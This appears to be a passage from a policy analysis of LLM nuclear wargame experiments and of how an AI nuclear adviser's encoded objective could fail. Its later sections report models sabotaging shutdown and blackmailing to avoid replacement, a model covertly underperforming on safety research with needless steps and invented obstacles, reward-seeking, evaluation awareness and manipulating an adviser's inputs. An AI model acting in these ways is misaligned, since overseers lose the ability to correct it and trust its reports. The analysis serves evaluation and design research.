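The argument that an enemy could exploit a cautious adviser rests mostly on arithmetic so far. Researchers can test it, at least roughly, by having language models play both sides of a simulated crisis over many turns, so that a player who holds back must respond to its rival's next move. These wargames also show how much the outcome depends on the objectives designers give the players.

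*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) established the basic method for this work. In each simulation, one model played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended towards arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Each nation had its own history and aims, but the experiment varied only the model and the opening situation (neutral, an invasion or a cyberattack). The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are now several generations old.

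### What Payne's players had to do to win

The tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* is the most detailed successor. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, declared an intention and then chose an action that didn't have to match it.

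The players chose from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 applied increasing pressure, ending with a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the players saw only the descriptions.

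The scoring rule made gaining territory the objective, although Payne assumed that players would want to keep their state secure. He notes that the code doesn't make this assumption explicit. After each turn, the player who had chosen the higher-numbered option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions didn't count deaths, so the survival weight, in the adviser program's terms, was close to zero. A player could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, as long as the other side didn't launch one on the same turn.

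One rule rewarded using a nuclear weapon early. A threat against the enemy's cities was rated 850 on the ladder but counted as only 350 in the territory calculation until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Suppose one player makes that threat while the other fights an all-out conventional war, rated 100. The gap is 250 before the first nuclear use and 750 after it, so the same threat gains about three times as much territory. Payne sensibly wanted to separate nuclear threats from nuclear use, but the rule also made first use more valuable. The players couldn't see these numbers, but they saw the result of every turn and could learn which moves gained territory.

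The written briefings also discouraged restraint. In the alliance scenario, backing down would lead three allies to reconsider their commitments. In the resource scenario, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win every mining concession. The regime-survival briefing described defeat as the end of the nation's independence and added that "all options must be considered". A player that took these briefings literally would treat backing down as almost the worst thing it could do.

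### How far each model climbed

The table gives each model's results over 14 appearances. Each game a model played against itself counts as two appearances, one for each side, but not as a win or a loss.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| "Tactical use" or higher (450+) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic threat or higher (850+) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
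| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wins and losses, no deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses, with deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in one of its six without. If the appearances were independent, chance would produce a split that uneven only about three times in 1,000. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, including the ones about a feared first strike and the regime's survival, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The deadline also changed the objective. Whoever held less territory on the last turn would lose, so a player that was behind had nothing to gain by holding back. In one resource game, GPT-5.2 gave this reason for using a nuclear weapon on the final turn, and it won.

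*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) offers cleaner evidence on deadlines because its two conditions differed only in whether the players knew when the game would end. Four models were tested in a two-player game. In each period, both players chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Every game stopped after ten periods at most. War broke out in 65 percent of the games when the players didn't know this limit and in all 80 games when they did. The result fits Axelrod's "shadow of the future", the idea that players cooperate more when they expect to keep interacting.

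Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved much as an adviser that weights survival heavily might. It wrote about recovering lost territory while avoiding nuclear use, and it usually did what it had declared. Its opponents came to expect restraint and seized territory. In one alliance game, Claude carried out a limited nuclear strike while GPT-5.2 was still only announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A larger nuclear arsenal didn't help GPT-5.2, since its rivals didn't expect it to use the weapons. It issued 241 of the tournament's 285 explicit conditional threats, compared with 34 from Claude, and seldom followed through on them.

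These defeats are the closest thing to experimental evidence that rivals will exploit a restrained player. When GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and little territory changed hands. Much as in the prisoner's dilemma, restraint was a serious disadvantage only when the other side did not practise it. However, the score was based on territory and did not include lives lost. A judge who cared mainly about survival might prefer some of GPT-5.2's defeats to some of Claude's victories, although GPT-5.2's restraint didn't stop its opponents from using nuclear weapons.

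In a regime-survival game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 threatened Gemini with a nuclear strike on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, while Gemini forecast a conventional offensive. Payne reads this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through. But GPT-5.2 had declared on turn 19 that it intended to launch this same nuclear campaign, so it could equally have been changing course as its time ran out.

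No player in any game used any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating move they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 percent of their moves. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation hard for models to learn, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is the scoring rule. Every concession had a negative number, so a player who made one would lose territory to any opponent who didn't concede at least as much, which gave players trying to win a good reason to avoid concessions.

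Opponents stepped down after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn. Many of those actions were signals or threats. After actions at 450 or above, the rate was 18 percent according to the paper's main text and 14 percent according to its appendix, a difference of one case if both refer to the same 28 actions. In his own summary, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) applies the 25 percent figure to tactical nuclear use, which makes such use look more effective than it was. It is also hard to tell whether nuclear threats failed to deter, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents stepped down when nobody had made a nuclear move.

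### The 95 percent figure and the accidental wars

Reports of the tournament differ on what its best-known figure, 95 percent, measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied it to signalling and threats. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that a tactical weapon was detonated in 20 of the 21 games. Both versions match the paper, which reports that both sides signalled in 95 percent of games and later gives the same figure for tactical use.

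The main problem is that the paper counts anything at 450 or above as tactical use, though that range includes two threats, at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. Of the 32 players who reached 450, 14 peaked at an actual nuclear strike, three ended in all-out war, and 15 peaked at a threat. Some of those 15 had certainly fired a weapon before that, but the totals don't show how many, so the 95 percent figure is an upper limit on the share of games with nuclear use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75 percent of games, which is close to the share of players (32 of 42) who reached 450.

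GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, and saying that it did so twice is another common error. The game had an accident rule to represent technical failures and unauthorised acts. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of several nuclear strikes on military targets in the disputed territory in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000, the level for all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, on turn 4 of a first-strike game.

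The paper explains this clearly in its main text, but it states in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, and it credits both wars to the model in its table of results. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to that way of counting. Jacobs made a related mistake in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*. The accident rule changed the models' moves in the 86 percent of games that had an accident, but Jacobs took these as games in which the models went further than their own reasoning supported.

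The program privately notified players when one of their moves had been an accident and prompted them to consider disclosing it. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and no player ever told its opponent that the escalation was unintended. Some planned to benefit from looking reckless, whereas contrite tit-for-tat, a reciprocal strategy, would have required them to accept the blame. But the scoring gave players no reason to be contrite, because an accident that moved a player up the ladder also gained it territory.

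### Objectives or training text

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a set of simulated crises in War on the Rocks in September 2026. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. After Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, they avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations. Then Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

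Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that models may struggle to de-escalate because of the text they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials usually express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore get a distorted picture of how leaders think. They present this as a plausible explanation and don't claim to have shown it.

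The results from Rivera and colleagues give them some support. GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other four models and was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. It was therefore the closest to the raw text, but such a model also tends to follow instructions less reliably, so the text is not the only possible cause. Payne suspects that human feedback explains GPT-5.2's restraint, by setting a high threshold for escalation that a deadline can overcome. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as almost the reverse, saying that this training produces escalation.

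Training text can't fully explain what League and Dawson saw, because the training text stayed the same when they changed Red's aim. It might still explain why Red pursued that aim with nuclear weapons instead of offering a trade or applying economic pressure. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu, and the players had no assigned goal at first. Either difference could explain the calmer games.

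A game with newer models also suggests that the objective influences nuclear use. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, play 54 matches on a small map where they gathered uranium, built missile silos and exchanged messages. Nuclear victories ended 46 of the matches, which Ricci attributes largely to the rules. A win scored 3 points, a peaceful draw 1, and a defeat or mutual destruction 0. Once a player was able to launch, launching could never lower its score, because it would score 0 either way if the opponent was about to launch and would win the match by launching if the opponent wasn't.

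A survival term would change that calculation. Suppose mutual destruction scored −10, a player who held back could expect a draw unless the opponent launched, and the opponent had a probability p of launching on the same turn. Launching would then score 3(1 − p) − 10p on average and holding back would score 1 − p, so holding back would be better whenever p was above one in six. Below that, launching would still be better, so this term would restrain the player only against an opponent that seemed fairly likely to launch.

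On present evidence, the objective seems to explain more of the escalation than the training text does. Payne and Ricci used scoring rules that rewarded escalation, and League and Dawson saw the same kind of player behave differently under a new objective. Training could still have an effect, because all three models in Payne's tournament played under the same scoring rule yet differed greatly in how soon and how far they escalated.

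### Telling a model to de-escalate

Users can also try to change a model's behaviour through its prompt, without changing the game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 points, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60 points, for nuclear escalation. They tested three additions to the prompt, each about 50 words or less. One summarised research on escalation. The other two required the model to write private thoughts before acting, one about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions and the other about ways to de-escalate.

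They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

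The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear actions, though these were already rare. The baseline rate of 0.08 per nation amounts to about six across all ten simulations. Some escalation remained under every version. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control the problem with little effort. They chose a poorly safeguarded model as a hard test, but users may be able to steer such a model away from restraint as easily as towards it.

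The experiment didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation could get an excellent escalation score by surrendering everything. The prompt that mentioned both objectives and risk reduced escalation half as much as the prompt that mentioned only de-escalation. Some of that difference may have come from nations giving up their aims. The same model played all eight nations, apparently with the same prompt, so no nation was in a position to exploit the others' restraint. The setup resembles GPT-5.2 playing itself more than GPT-5.2 playing Claude.

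Lowering the model's temperature without changing its instructions cut escalation almost as much as the best prompt did. An experimenter who compared a survival instruction at a low temperature with a baseline at a high one could therefore easily mistake the effect of temperature for an effect of the instruction.

### What a decisive test would vary

Nobody seems to have published a multi-turn simulation that varies survival and reciprocity instructions separately, or a rerun of Payne's tournament on the models of late 2026. The recent benchmark from Scale AI and CSIS tests single decisions, so it can't show how a rival would respond. League and Dawson have proposed the closest experiment, a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model version. It would compare assigned goals with self-chosen ones, and moves picked from a menu with free-form moves. The results would help identify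 what causes escalation, but they wouldn't show the effect of the proposed survival or reciprocity terms.

A test of those terms needs at least four groups of games, with a survival instruction, a reciprocity instruction, both, or neither. The survival instruction might ask players to minimise deaths on both sides, and the reciprocity instruction might ask them to match the other side's last move, whether it escalated or de-escalated the crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that players use nuclear weapons in 60 percent of games with neither instruction, 30 percent with survival alone and 50 percent with reciprocity alone. If the effects added up, the rate with both would be 20 percent. If it were 45 percent instead, adding reciprocity would have undone half of the benefit of the survival instruction, even though each instruction reduced nuclear use on its own.

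Detecting a fall from 50 to 30 percent with reasonable reliability takes about 90 games per group, or 360 for each model. Measuring how the two instructions interact takes about twice as many for an effect of the same size. Software can run this many games. The Heritage Foundation (2026) ran each of its scenarios 100 times with GPT-5.1 while varying nuclear postures and the conditions for first use. But it also randomised alliance cohesion, leaders' appetite for risk and other assumptions between runs, which helps in exploring many possible wars but makes it harder to isolate one cause.

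*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates a single choice by using nine prewritten rounds of an escalating crisis and letting the model choose only the final move. Only the language of the prompt varied. Varying the objective instead would cleanly measure how an instruction affects that choice. Full games would still be necessary, because a fixed history gives the opponent no chance to exploit the player.

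Giving both sides the survival instruction tests whether restraint can last, but some games would also have to give it to only one side, to measure what that side loses by showing restraint. Designers could then raise the stated survival weight from 1 to 3 to 10 and check whether the model's choices change to match, which would be direct evidence on whether a written weight determines its advice. For the results to be meaningful, the scoring must not reward the side that escalates further, and the experimenters should record deaths, territory and the moves players chose before any accident. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) has already added measures of legal and moral risk to this kind of simulation.

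Something also has to decide what each free-form move achieves. If another language model does this, it may add escalation of its own. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists this among five ways that such wargames can fail, and argues that no such wargame should inform doctrine or crisis response without an auditable safety case. For now, the paper proposes using them to stress-test models that might influence decisions. These tests could therefore be enough to reject an objective, but not to approve one.

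The test would need several models, since running one model a thousand times only measures that model's biases more precisely. The scenario should also be unfamiliar. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the war, so the model was probably reproducing the historical record.

Human teams should play the same scenarios as the models, under the same instructions. *AI Arms and Influence* cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis, but those models are old and the experiment didn't test these objectives. Human players are also an imperfect standard, because games encourage them to act and they don't risk dying in the war. But if the reciprocity instruction made experts and models escalate by similar amounts, the instruction would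 be the likely cause, and replacing the model wouldn't solve the problem.

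## How an encoded objective can fail in training and in use

Simulated crises can test an objective only against what the experimenters record, and the experimenters may overlook the same things the designers did. American nuclear planners made this kind of omission for decades by leaving fire out of their standard measure of damage.

### A damage score without fire

The measure is damage expectancy, the chance that an attack does a required level of damage to its target. For a single weapon, planners multiply the chance that it arrives by the chance that it then does enough damage. Eden's *Whole World on Fire* traces how planners came to predict that damage from blast alone, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In her example, retold in a 2005 review of the book, a 300-kiloton weapon exploding over the Pentagon would set about 45 to 60 square miles on fire. According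 to the blog post *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates*, fire from almost any strategic weapon would do damage 2 to 5 times as far out as the blast, and so over 4 to 25 times the area.

Leaving out fire made each weapon look weaker, so planners needed more of them. Suppose they want a damage expectancy of at least 90 percent for each target, and each weapon has an 80 percent chance of arriving. If the blast from a weapon that arrives does enough damage 70 percent of the time, one weapon gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent. Two independent weapons give 81 percent and three give 91 percent, so each target needs three. If counting fire raises that 70 percent to 95 percent, one weapon gives 76 percent and two give 94 percent, so two are enough. Across 1,000 such targets, planners who count only blast would need 3,000 weapons instead of 2,000.

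An AI adviser that inherited this measure would also undercount the people those weapons killed, so its survival term would understate the harm of a large attack. Its damage term would meanwhile lead it to recommend a larger attack than the task needed.

How far planners were to blame is disputed. A critical review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire* in Physics Today found no conspiracy and pointed out that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s. In a letter to the magazine, a specialist in blast effects agreed with Eden that early targeting plans might have looked different if fire had received as much effort as blast. But the lack of methods can't explain why fire was left out of the war plans in the early 1990s. It was close to being included when Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the targeting staff, cancelled the research. The National Security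 Archive quotes his view that "fire is gravy", meaning that it only adds to the damage and doesn't need to be measured. That is reasonable for a planner who wants to guarantee a minimum level of damage, but that minimum is a bad estimate of how many people will die.

Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich note that planners need accurate predictions both to meet their damage goals and to limit casualties. An inspector could look for omitted effects by doubling each known effect of a nuclear weapon in the program's model and checking whether the score changes. If a well-documented effect never changes the score, the score may not account for it.

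Designers can also measure the right thing at the wrong time. With funding from the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, trained programs to defend simulated computer networks. The usual score was based on the network's state at the end of each step, which left out intrusions the defender had repaired within the step, so they checked after every action instead. Similarly, an exercise scored only by how the crisis ended would give full marks to an adviser whose bad advice nearly caused a launch before somebody stopped it.

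Bates and colleagues also compared a penalty for each compromised machine with a simple reward for having none. When the attacker moved first on a 50-machine network, the simple reward produced the best possible score, −0.9, and the penalty produced −7.7. When the defender moved first and had no decoys, the penalty did better, scoring −8.3 against −12.7 for the simple reward. A single plain goal may therefore avoid some of the distortions of a detailed score, but designers can't assume it will.

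### Goods that the objective leaves out

Planners who learn that they have mismeasured damage can correct the measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the objective omits some of the things people value. In the paper's model, the objective counts only some of the goods in the world, and a system keeps improving those as far as resources allow.

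They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted good ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could give up a little more of it to gain a little of a good that its objective includes. Their main theorem is that the overall result can then become worse than any given level. The theorem assumes that more of each good is always better, that resources are limited, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or unacceptable. It also requires that at least one omitted good can fall very low and that the system pursues a fixed objective to its limit.

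Suppose a program helps to run a country's nuclear command system over several years. Four goods matter equally: fast warning, bombers that can survive an attack, protection against accidents, and contact with the other government. The program's objective includes only the first two. The resource limit, taken from an example in the paper, is that the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100.

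| Stage | Each named good | Each omitted good | Total of named goods | Total of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Late | 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The program does good at first, because the country had neglected warning and bombers, but later it does harm. Between the last two stages, the named goods improve by about 4 percent while the total of all four goods falls by about a fifth. Officials who watched only the named scores would see steady progress throughout. To notice the damage, they would have to track some measures they had deliberately kept out of the objective.

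The theorem applies weakly to an adviser that ranks three responses in one crisis, because such an adviser can't push anything to its limit. Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting a system's capabilities, and a short menu of responses is one way to do that. A program that writes its own plans, or adjusts alert routines for years, is much closer to the theorem's model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either keeping the omitted goods unchanged or having people continually revise the objective to name the goods they currently care about most. Revision works only if the system changes the world more slowly than people can react. A peacetime planning tool could meet that condition, but an AI adviser in a fifteen-minute missile crisis couldn't.

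### Pleasing the grader

Suppose designers use the survival and reciprocity weights as a training reward, and a grader (software or a panel of officers) scores each piece of advice. The model might learn to recommend what the weights favour, or it might learn to predict what the grader will score highly and recommend that, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader scores correctly, both produce the same advice, so training rewards them equally.

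In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that follow the developer's leadership. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while the developer's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise. A model that followed the leadership would tend to keep the promise after training on the first set and break it after training on the second, while a reward-seeker would do the opposite.

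They ran this test on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the behaviour the grader supposedly rewards from 33 to 86 points.

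Other evidence suggests that reward-seeking is avoidable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after similar training and didn't find the effect. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in tests by the security startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent. Those rates are reassuring about cheating but are weaker evidence about reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model would also avoid cheating if it expected its grader to punish it.

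Training can also spread habits that nobody scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with the score / average score.

Suppose half of a model's trial answers sound firm and half sound cautious. The firm ones happen to contain better logistics, so they score 6 on average against 4. If answers become more common in proportion to their scores, the share of firm answers grows each round by the covariance between firmness and score divided by the average score. In the first round that is 0.5 divided by 5, which raises the share from 50 to 60 percent. After five rounds it is about 88 percent, although firmness itself is never rewarded. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that was positively correlated with the rewarded quality also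 spread, and one that was negatively correlated declined. In a nuclear adviser, the trait that spreads could be a tendency to favor threats.

Designers would sensibly want to train an adviser on many kinds of crisis, but *Physics of RL* suggests a drawback. In its toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because working out what the grader rewards earns reward in every setting, while a narrower habit earns it in only a few. Teun van der Weij and colleagues aim to make such arguments quantitative in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

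The practical test for an adviser is to keep the crisis the same, change only what the model believes about who is scoring it, and see whether the ranking changes. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough, because on tests designed to bring out grader-pleasing behaviour, the o3 versions showed it in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but mentioned a grader in only 30 to 32 percent. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't enough either, because a model may recognise the test and side with the user to get a good mark.

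### Whose survival the model learns to protect

A system trained with a survival term could also learn to preserve the wrong thing. Højmark and colleagues recall a video game example in which a program rewarded for collecting a coin learned instead to run to the right. A nuclear adviser's training could be ambiguous in the same way. If the command system, including the adviser, is still running at the end of every exercise in which the country survives, the adviser is rewarded for its own survival as well as the country's.

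An encoded objective can also fail when the system has learned it correctly. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Clark describes the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. A heavy survival weight strengthens that reason. Suppose a program estimates that the chance of war would rise from 2 to 3 percent without its advice. With a catastrophe weight of 100, switching the program off adds 1 to the expected loss, which is less than many ordinary losses on a scale of 0 to 10. With a weight of 10,000, it adds 100, ten times the largest ordinary loss.

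AI models have sometimes acted to protect themselves in tests. *What AI's Leaders Dangerously Misunderstand About AI* (Zuesse, 2026) reprints a ChatGPT answer about these tests, which is a weak source, but the experiments are well known. In tests by Palisade Research, o3 sometimes altered a shutdown mechanism to keep working. In Anthropic's tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee when this served an assigned goal, for example by preventing their replacement. Anthropic later changed its safety training and reported that newer Claude models no longer did this in the same test. None of these models had an objective with a term for a country's survival, so the results don't show whether adding one would make self-protection more common.

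Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments on how far trained habits spread. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 Anthropic trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks it could find. That model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere, unless a prompt presented the request as graded. A model trained to value a country's survival might therefore develop a general attachment to survival, including its own, as the first result suggests, or the concern might stay within the kind of exercise that taught it, as the second suggests.

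Good behavior can also spread beyond the examples used to train it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in desirable traits, including corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), into a model's ordinary training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. This supports training an adviser to accept shutdown alongside any survival term, although the exercises would still have to check that each remains effective in the presence of the other.

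A test for self-protection needs scenarios in which the country does better if someone switches the program off, for instance because it is relaying corrupted data. A self-protective program would rate its own removal worse than an otherwise identical removal of another tool. Designers can also keep decisions about the program's operation out of the options it ranks. Like the ban on strikes based on a single sensor, this rule requires no estimate of the chance of war.

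### Worse work without a refusal

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did poor work on safety research without telling anyone, which OpenAI calls covert underperformance. thezvi quotes the findings at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Staff had noticed the model adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist.

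Researchers measured this with pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account, reports that Astra completed about 16 percent of the items on a hidden checklist when the work looked like research on AI capabilities, and about 10 percent when it looked like safety research. Leaving out open refusals reduced the gap from 6 points to 5. Leaving out runs in which the model's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help reduced it to 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 only after the researchers also removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. Those doubts might have caused the poor work, or the tasks might have prompted both the doubts and the poor work.

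OpenAI found no sign that the model was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is excessive caution about work that resembles something harmful, such as training a model to evade monitors. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. Quiet withholding scored higher with one grader in that training than either refusing or doing the full task, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the gap to grow.

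Much of a nuclear adviser's work resembles something harmful. Suppose that, for that reason, the model that scores the three responses carelessly gives the strike option a reciprocity score of 7 instead of 9. In a real attack, with weights of 3 for survival and 5 for reciprocity, the total for striking falls from 48 to 38, and dispersal scores highest with 41. An auditor who checked the weights would not find the error, because the weights would be exactly as the designers wrote them.

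Astra neglected safety tasks, so that result should concern even people who oppose nuclear use. The nuclear equivalents would include attacking a country's own warning system to find its weaknesses, or simulating an enemy's first strike to see whether the country's submarines survive. If an AI did such work badly without saying so, the country could believe its forces were safer than they are, whereas if the AI openly refused, a leader could at least ask someone else.

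Telling the model to be careful made the gap about 50 percent larger. Anyone writing instructions for a nuclear adviser would be tempted to include that phrase. To detect the problem, testers would have to compare the work the model completes on pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they mention nuclear weapons. Asking the model whether it is willing to help wouldn't reveal much.

### Shaping what the program sees

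An opponent can influence the advisory program's inputs without changing its weights or training. Those inputs come from sensors, intelligence reports and the opponent's visible behaviour. The opponent controls some of that behaviour and may be able to distort the sensor data and intelligence reports.

This is easier for an opponent who knows the weights, because they can calculate where the ranking changes. In the missile example with weights of 3 and 5, waiting ranks first until the estimated chance of a real attack reaches about 78 percent. An opponent who knew that figure and had a rough idea of the current estimate would know how far the estimate had to move. An attacker would want to keep the estimate low until it was too late. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight would want to push it up.

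With weights of 3 and 1, waiting ranks first whatever the probability that the missiles are real, so a false report on that question could not change the recommendation. Designers can therefore compare sets of weights by how large an input error it takes to change the recommendation. But an opponent may exploit an adviser that always recommends waiting, as the simulated crises suggested.

In use, the program could rerun its ranking with each source of information left out in turn. If removing a single source changes the top option, the leader should hear that first. Analysts could also check whether an adversary's activity repeatedly stops just short of a point where the advice would change, which would suggest that the weights have leaked.

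### What a written number makes worse

Defenders of explicit weights can fairly reply that unwritten objectives share most of these faults. Planners working without AI left fire out of their calculations. Astra's poor work on safety research did not come from a nuclear objective, and governments deceived one another's leaders long before software advised them. The table gives a rough judgement of what writing down a weight would change in each case and how well testers could find the fault before anyone relied on the system.

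| Failure | Effect of writing the weight down | Prospect of catching it before use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | Entrenches the error but exposes it to outsiders | Good, where physical evidence exists |
| Omitted good | Worse, unless people keep revising the formula | Poor, if nobody has thought of it |
| Reward-seeking | Worse only if the weight becomes a training reward | Uncertain |
| Self-preservation | Possibly worse with a very large weight | Uncertain |
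| Covert underperformance | Little direct effect | Fair, with matched tasks |
| Manipulated inputs | Worse if the weight leaks | Good for known tipping points |

A fixed formula does the most harm to goods it omits. An official who has never listed contact with the other government among her goals may still object to a plan that would cut the telephone line, but a formula that omits contact gives no weight to losing it. A fixed formula also makes manipulation worse, because an opponent who has read the formula's weights can exploit them more easily than one who must guess at a leader's priorities.

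A written formula can be safer than a trained model when reward-seeking is the concern. If ordinary software calculates the ranking directly from the weights, no training is involved, so the software can't learn to produce rankings that please people. Inspectors can also compare a language model's advice with the formula's ranking, which they couldn't do without written weights. If the advice and the ranking disagree, either the inputs differ or something other than the stated weights is influencing the model.

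### What testers could find without a war

There is no record of good and bad advice in nuclear war, so testers can mostly find only the faults they can check another way. They can compare estimates of fire damage with evidence from burnt cities, and they can calculate the tipping points in a weighted sum. With matched tasks, testers don't need to know the right answer, because they are checking whether the system does equally good work on two equivalent questions.

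Failure rates are harder to establish. If an adviser goes through 1,000 independent exercises without a certain fault, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate in such exercises is below 0.3 percent. This bound applies to a real crisis only if the model behaves the same way there as in the exercises. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra often detected that it was being evaluated, and that Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, thought this undermined its tests. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor showed more signs of such awareness and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

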